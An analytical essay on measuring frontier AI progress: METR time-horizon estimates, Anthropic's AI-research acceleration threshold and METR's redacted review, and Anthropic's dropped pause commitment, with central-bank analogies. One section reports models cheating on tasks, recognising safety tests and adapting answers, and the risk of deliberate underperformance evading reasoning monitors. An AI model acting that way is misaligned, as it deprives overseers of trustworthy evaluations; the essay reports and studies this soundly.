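METR calculates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks from the original set and recalculating the horizon. When few tasks are close to the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the result depends heavily on which of them are drawn. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound is about eleven times the lower.

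Once a model solves most of even the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any task in the test set. METR then has to extend the curve past its data, so the estimate depends on the shape METR assumes for the curve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

METR's published readings rose quickly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

| Added to METR's page | Model | Time horizon |
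|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours |

While Opus 4.5 was still the leader, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the predicted 24 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that this was twice the previous leader's horizon, and warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

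METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. The website Tokenfeed reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours was the most METR could reliably measure. When it added the model to its page on 8 May, it posted a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

The interval contains little information. Under the formula with b equal to 1, the model would complete about 35 per cent of 16-hour tasks if its horizon were 8.5 hours, and about 77 per cent if it were 55 hours. METR had only a handful of tasks that long, so a few successes or failures could move the estimate from one end of the interval to the other.

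*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's improvement, argues that the true horizon was probably above 40 hours. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. But by the same formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 29 per cent of 40-hour tasks, so it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of solving at least two out of three. The result makes a longer horizon more likely but doesn't establish it.

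### The November 2026 update

METR then added tasks that take people far longer than its old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best models in March 2025 had horizons of about an hour. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

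This 27-hour reading is hard to compare with the 16-hour reading from the spring. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 16 hours in March, they would have passed 70 hours by November. The new tasks may give lower readings than the old ones for the same model, or the spring reading may have been too high. A safety margin would have to allow for the interval for Mythos Preview, which alone spans nearly ten months of progress at the November pace.

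METR also added open-ended tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because its results may take months to appear. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish.

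The gap is also large in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how models perform inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam's estimate for the best model at the start of September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. The internal horizon had also grown far more slowly since June than the benchmarks implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

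Naam's ratios probably overstate the difference. The benchmark figures are conversions from a capabilities index, not METR's own measurements. An 80 per cent standard is also very demanding for everyday requests, because even a perfect model will miss it if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible as stated. But METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

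The relevant figure depends on the danger. An attack on a computer system clearly succeeds or fails, so the horizon on checkable tasks is the better guide to that threat. AI research also takes judgement about which questions to pursue, so the 27-hour figure may overstate how close models are to automating it. METR had warned in January that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

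By the autumn METR was also relying on other evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

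### What longer tasks would not fix

A set with hundreds of week-long tasks would narrow the intervals, but weak elicitation could still make the readings too low. Set-up mistakes don't cancel out across models, because a poor scaffold can make an able model fail but a good one can't make a model succeed at something beyond its ability. The first readings of a new model are the most likely to be too low, because testers have had the least practice with it. The effect can be large. If better tools raise a model's success rate on tasks at its measured horizon from 50 to 67 per cent, the formula with b equal to 1 doubles the horizon, which equals 3.6 months of progress at the November pace.

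Cheating causes the opposite error, because a reviewer who misses it counts a failure as a success. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI monitors reading GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The same monitoring helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An outside tester therefore depends partly on what the developer is willing to disclose.

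Even perfect elicitation would measure only what the model can do on the day of the test. Users later connect it to better tools, and the developer may train it further. METR tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, and recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 in September, before the November release. A developer can test a model again after changing it, but cannot test it with tools that nobody has built yet. Similarly, Orphanides and van Norden found that most of the revision error in output gaps came from later events, not from faulty data. The problem is worse if a model's weights are stolen, because the thief can keep improving the model after the developer has stopped.

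The model may also suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 per cent of cases. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

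The 96 per cent figure means that good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, not that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96 per cent of cases or hid any abilities. Anthropic's audits are more direct evidence of an effect. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, the company found internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

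The worry with a capability threshold is that a model might deliberately score low, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. None of these results shows that happening, but it would be hard to detect. METR's check on GPT-5 relied on monitoring the model's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

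### Are the doublings equal steps?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection that would apply even if every reading were exact. To say that AI is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. Someone who gets six answers right in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first person is 50 per cent better.

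The time horizon measures the length of tasks in hours. That unit makes it look more solid, but a two-hour task need not take twice the ability of a one-hour task. Lewis points out that if ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the increase from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. If each doubling were an equal step in ability instead, the same readings would show steady growth. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

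Lewis thinks agreement between different measures is weaker support than it looks. People who write benchmarks choose questions that separate the current models, so several measures may appear to accelerate at once because the tests changed. Lewis suggests this could explain why both the time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index showed an acceleration in 2024.

Lewis accepts that the rough order of models still holds. Mythos Preview is very probably more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever the size of the difference. A trend in the hours themselves also holds as a forecast about tasks of this kind, though not about ability in general. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons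 themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the timings as large as the differences between people would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the November pace. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not check.

Similarly, Staiger and colleagues could estimate how strongly unemployment affected inflation much better than they could locate the natural rate. To use METR's trend as a warning, a developer would have to know how many hours of time horizon correspond to a dangerous ability. A developer can tell from a ranking alone whether a model has passed another model that is known to be dangerous. But estimating how many months remain before that point requires a number for the threshold, which neither a doubling time nor a longer set of tasks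 provides.

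## Anthropic's threshold for AI research speed in 2026: an estimate just below the line

A developer can use a trend as a warning only if it knows what number to watch for. Anthropic has chosen a threshold for the speed of its own research, which it counts as crossed if AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, it privately estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of just under two. METR's researchers then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data but could not say for certain whether the company had crossed the threshold.

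### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this with both the rate it would expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen, in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D" (research and development).
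- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring "even greater acceleration".

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so a single lucky release can't raise the threshold. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, which together have the effect of nine times the computing power. Two such years have the effect of 9 × 9, or 81, times the computing power, so one year at double the rate must do the same.

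*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. In the policy's example, if computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the usual speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

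Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it is now speeding up the researchers' work about tenfold.

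This rough calculation helps explain why a factor of two is a sensible place for an alarm. By that point AI must be doing a large part of the work, and each better model could do more of it, though nothing special happens at exactly two.

Faster research is indirectly dangerous because models could reach other thresholds, such as those for weapons or sabotage, before anyone is ready. At double the pace, models improve as much during a six-month delay in testing and safeguards as they previously did in twelve months. The doubling is therefore an early warning, and Anthropic could cross this threshold while its current models still posed little risk of catastrophe.

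A threshold set at full automation would be crossed much later. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. Anthropic updated the threshold before its next report, in August.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up factor

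Anthropic tracks overall progress with AECI, its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, on the same scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

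C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. A model that scores 90 per cent on an easy benchmark and 20 per cent on a hard one gets an ability estimate between the two difficulties. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

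Analysts measure a speed-up by plotting each model's ability against its date and fitting one straight line up to a chosen month and another after it. The speed-up is the second slope divided by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

This assumes that every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress, and Lewis doubts anyone can establish this for AI. A different assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks can stretch the top of the scale and make a steady trend look like an acceleration, or compress it and hide a real acceleration.

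An average over many benchmarks can also miss an improvement in the ability that matters most. The August risk report covered an unreleased model, Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios the model was one of many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had not trained Model 2 in the general skills that AECI rewards.

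### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Last day that Anthropic's August risk report covers | 0 |
| 12 August | METR's staff begin work at Anthropic | 28 |
| 14 August | Axios reports on the risk report | 30 |
| 29 October | METR's stay ends | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the report and a broader assessment | 113 |
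| 10 November | Anthropic discloses that it has met the threshold | 118 |

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

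Brinsa and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, both report that METR used the private report's figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally true, but the criticism is fair because 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

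In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

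In 2025, Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. By that standard, a doubling that "seems plausible" would have been enough to treat this threshold as met in July. The 2026 policy is less cautious. It requires Anthropic to determine that progress has doubled or will double, and plausibility is enough only for the claim that automation is a substantial cause. Anthropic therefore followed its policy, which gave it no reason to act on an estimate just below the threshold.

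The outside check came 113 days after the models it covered. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that used to take about seven and a half months. Some of the delay improved the check, since METR needed time to study the data. But a review that takes that long can't give much warning if the company is already using its next models for research.

### METR's estimate for October

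On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

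The table gives METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) reports these estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI scores under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
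| Models from all developers, not only Anthropic | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmarks alone can show. The low end would mean that progress has hardly sped up, while the high end would mean that Anthropic passed the threshold long ago.

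METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, so a comparison that includes every developer's models would be a weaker measure of Anthropic's real progress.

The choice of models matters because a single large jump can look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. Including Anthropic's newer unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting change, because they continue the steeper trend. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate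 the contrast.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. As with METR's time horizons, progress on tasks a computer can mark may not carry over to open-ended work.

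### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. METR was much less certain about AI's share than about compute, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

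Interviews supported more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's guess of tenfold, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, and an experiment that takes less time to set up may still have to wait for computing power.

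Cotra concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Both conditions seem to hold if progress has doubled and AI is the main reason. But the policy's baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and that pace may also have risen. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Other causes, such as hiring, account for the remaining 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. AI has then multiplied the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

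On this stricter reading, with AI's share still at 80 per cent, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to meet the threshold. That is close to the top of METR's interval. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI helped much, which may have been faster than the average over METR's baseline period. METR's central figures therefore don't establish Cotra's conclusion, though it could still be right.

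### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders can still examine the argument from AECI scores. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration, and Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. Readers would need these parts to judge whether the threshold's second condition is met and whether the acceleration will continue. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have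 to take this largely on trust.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research would add to the danger that the threshold is meant to flag. It is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. The redactions hide the evidence that outsiders would need to judge how much of the material needed protection. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

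More disclosure would allow better criticism but might not produce agreement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. METR's staff had neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to.

A government or another evaluator could check the work without publishing the secrets. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If two such groups studied the same data separately, how closely they agreed would give outsiders some idea of how much the conclusions depend on judgement.

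### Why there may never be a final figure

The speed-up is a real-time estimate, like estimates of the output gap in the 1970s, and analysts have already revised it. Mowshowitz notes that it rose from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in its report on a smaller Haiku model, then to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

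Part of the problem is that analysts have to judge a trend at its latest point, as they do with the output gap. Another year of models should show whether the steeper line continued or Anthropic had one good year.

But later data will not show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Estimates of potential output improve in hindsight because output tends to return to its old path after a slump. Anthropic, by contrast, is unlikely to build another generation of models without AI's help. Any comparison with unassisted progress will therefore always depend on a stretch of months that ended in 2025 and, increasingly, on guesses about how hiring and computing power would have changed the pace since then.

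A baseline can be too high or too low. Officials in 1970 based theirs on two decades of unusually fast growth, so they thought the economy had more room to grow than it did. If Anthropic's baseline comes from an unusually slow period, the estimate will overstate the speed-up and may set off a false alarm.

Orphanides could also reconstruct the old estimates of the output gap because the Commerce Department had published them every month. A future researcher would need Anthropic's private records to reconstruct the company's estimates.

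### What Anthropic did next

Zinner traces how Anthropic revised the filing for its share sale twice in about two weeks. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met.

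Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects. That is an advantage over the Federal Reserve's guidance of September 2020, which required officials to wait until inflation had reached 2 per cent. Benchmark scores reflect research that has already been done, so a company that waited for them would respond late.

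However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had already redacted forecasts for future models from METR's study. It said it was still assessing the data and would publish more. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

Under that policy, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical work on its models, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". AI systems would search these logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. The company also plans to do ambitious security research, check its models' behaviour systematically, and find jailbreaks more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them. By 19 November, Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report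 cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

These plans do not include slowing down. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this threshold. It says developers should be able to make a strong case that even leading states could not steal their models to cause a catastrophe, that insiders could not misuse them, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's policy states that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

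## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was once willing to act alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

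The promise to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors with weak safeguards. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, though it would then urge the US government to regulate.

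Smaller edits also loosened Anthropic's commitments. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 safeguards did not have to stop technically sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard days before activating the safeguards that had to meet it.

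### What replaced the pause

Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protecting models from theft by governments is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

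The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, must approve the report if its argument depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway.

A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but calls "not hard commitments". One goal was that by January 2027, Anthropic would be at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026 with an automated system.

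### When Anthropic would still delay

The policy now commits Anthropic to delay development and release in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, those that meet the policy's threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
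- **Its competitors are safe.** It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

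Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards. Anthropic also accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. Because it determined in November that it had met its research threshold, whether it must delay depends mainly on what it knows about its rivals.

Anthropic kept both commitments in the current version, 3.4. Since April the policy has also said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. Outsiders can't hold the company to this statement, because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against one.

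### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company said in February that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In June it called for a coordinated pause and said that stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

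The company had also expected thresholds to produce agreement among governments and developers. When a model reached one, Anthropic would show them its evidence and ask them to act too. But Anthropic could not tell clearly from its tests whether its models had crossed the thresholds, and it found that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Meanwhile, US politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

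A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later thresholds on its own. The research organisation RAND says that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a unilateral promise to pause was never a good idea. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He thought the company could have the required security by then only if it paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so much that the effect would be similar.

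Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. His account is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, although he is defending his own work.

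Supporters of a pause hoped that it would alarm politicians into acting, but Karnofsky expects that pausing while the evidence is ambiguous would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thinks people work harder towards a goal they can reach, as a runner does when trying for a personal best instead of a world record. His example is Anthropic's filters against weapons requests, which were difficult but achievable.

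### The critics

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Some critics say its employees told them outright that it had. One says that employees described the policy more than a dozen times as tying the company to the mast. Others say that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specific examples. His own position was fairly consistent, since his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested escape clauses, but that doesn't show what other employees told people.

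If the pressure Karnofsky describes from the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its models, the company could instead have kept the threat and let outsiders judge the models. Anthropic said there were no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review. METR has since reviewed part of a risk report, but the review took months, and METR's staff could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

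Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and paused. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have benefited from arguing that its models added little risk. They preferred that Anthropic openly drop the promise and explain why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

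They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will weaken their promises without adopting the new reports. They also list less burdensome ways the company could have bound itself, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

### Time inconsistency

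A promise can be worth making but not worth keeping when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for flood defences there. Once people have built houses, the defences are worth paying for, so the government pays. People expect this and build anyway.

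A central bank can be caught in the same way. Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when people predict inflation correctly, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by a point for a while. The bank would like 2 per cent inflation and 4 per cent unemployment, and measures harm like this:

harm = (inflation − 2)² + (unemployment − 4)²

If the bank promises 2 per cent inflation and keeps its promise, unemployment is 6 per cent and the harm is 0 + 4, or 4. But once people have agreed wages based on 2 per cent, the bank can raise inflation to 3 per cent. Unemployment then falls to 5 per cent and the harm falls to 1 + 1, or 2.

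People learn to expect this and ask for larger raises. The process stops when they expect 4 per cent inflation, because raising inflation to 5 per cent would then increase the harm from 8 to 10. Unemployment is back at 6 per cent and the harm is 8, twice what it would have been if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

Anthropic's promise had a similar structure. In 2023 it required little of the company, and it gave staff a reason to build safeguards and outsiders a reason to trust the company. By the time a pause was due, Anthropic would already have received most of those benefits, and pausing would mean falling behind rivals. Anyone who expected the company to reconsider at that point had little reason to rely on the promise.

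Karnofsky says Anthropic withdrew the promise because it learned from experience that the promise was badly designed. Time inconsistency would not require learning anything new, because the temptation to break a promise is predictable from the start. The timing fits both explanations. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, before any model had needed even ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic made the change when the more demanding thresholds were getting close. In November 2026 it determined that it had met its threshold for AI research. That threshold had replaced one that Karnofsky thought would require a pause under the old policy. The promise would therefore probably have required a pause less than nine months after the company withdrew it.

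### How central banks made their promises credible

Governments reduced the problem by giving the decision to people with less reason to break the promise. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets the president remove them only for cause. They don't have to win elections, so they have less reason than politicians to seek lower unemployment before one.

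Many countries added a published target. Under a 1989 law in New Zealand, the government and the head of the central bank agreed on an inflation target, and the government could dismiss the head for missing it. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, but the government still chooses the inflation target. The Bank's governor must publish a letter explaining any miss of more than a percentage point. The Federal Reserve announced its 2 per cent target in 2012, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

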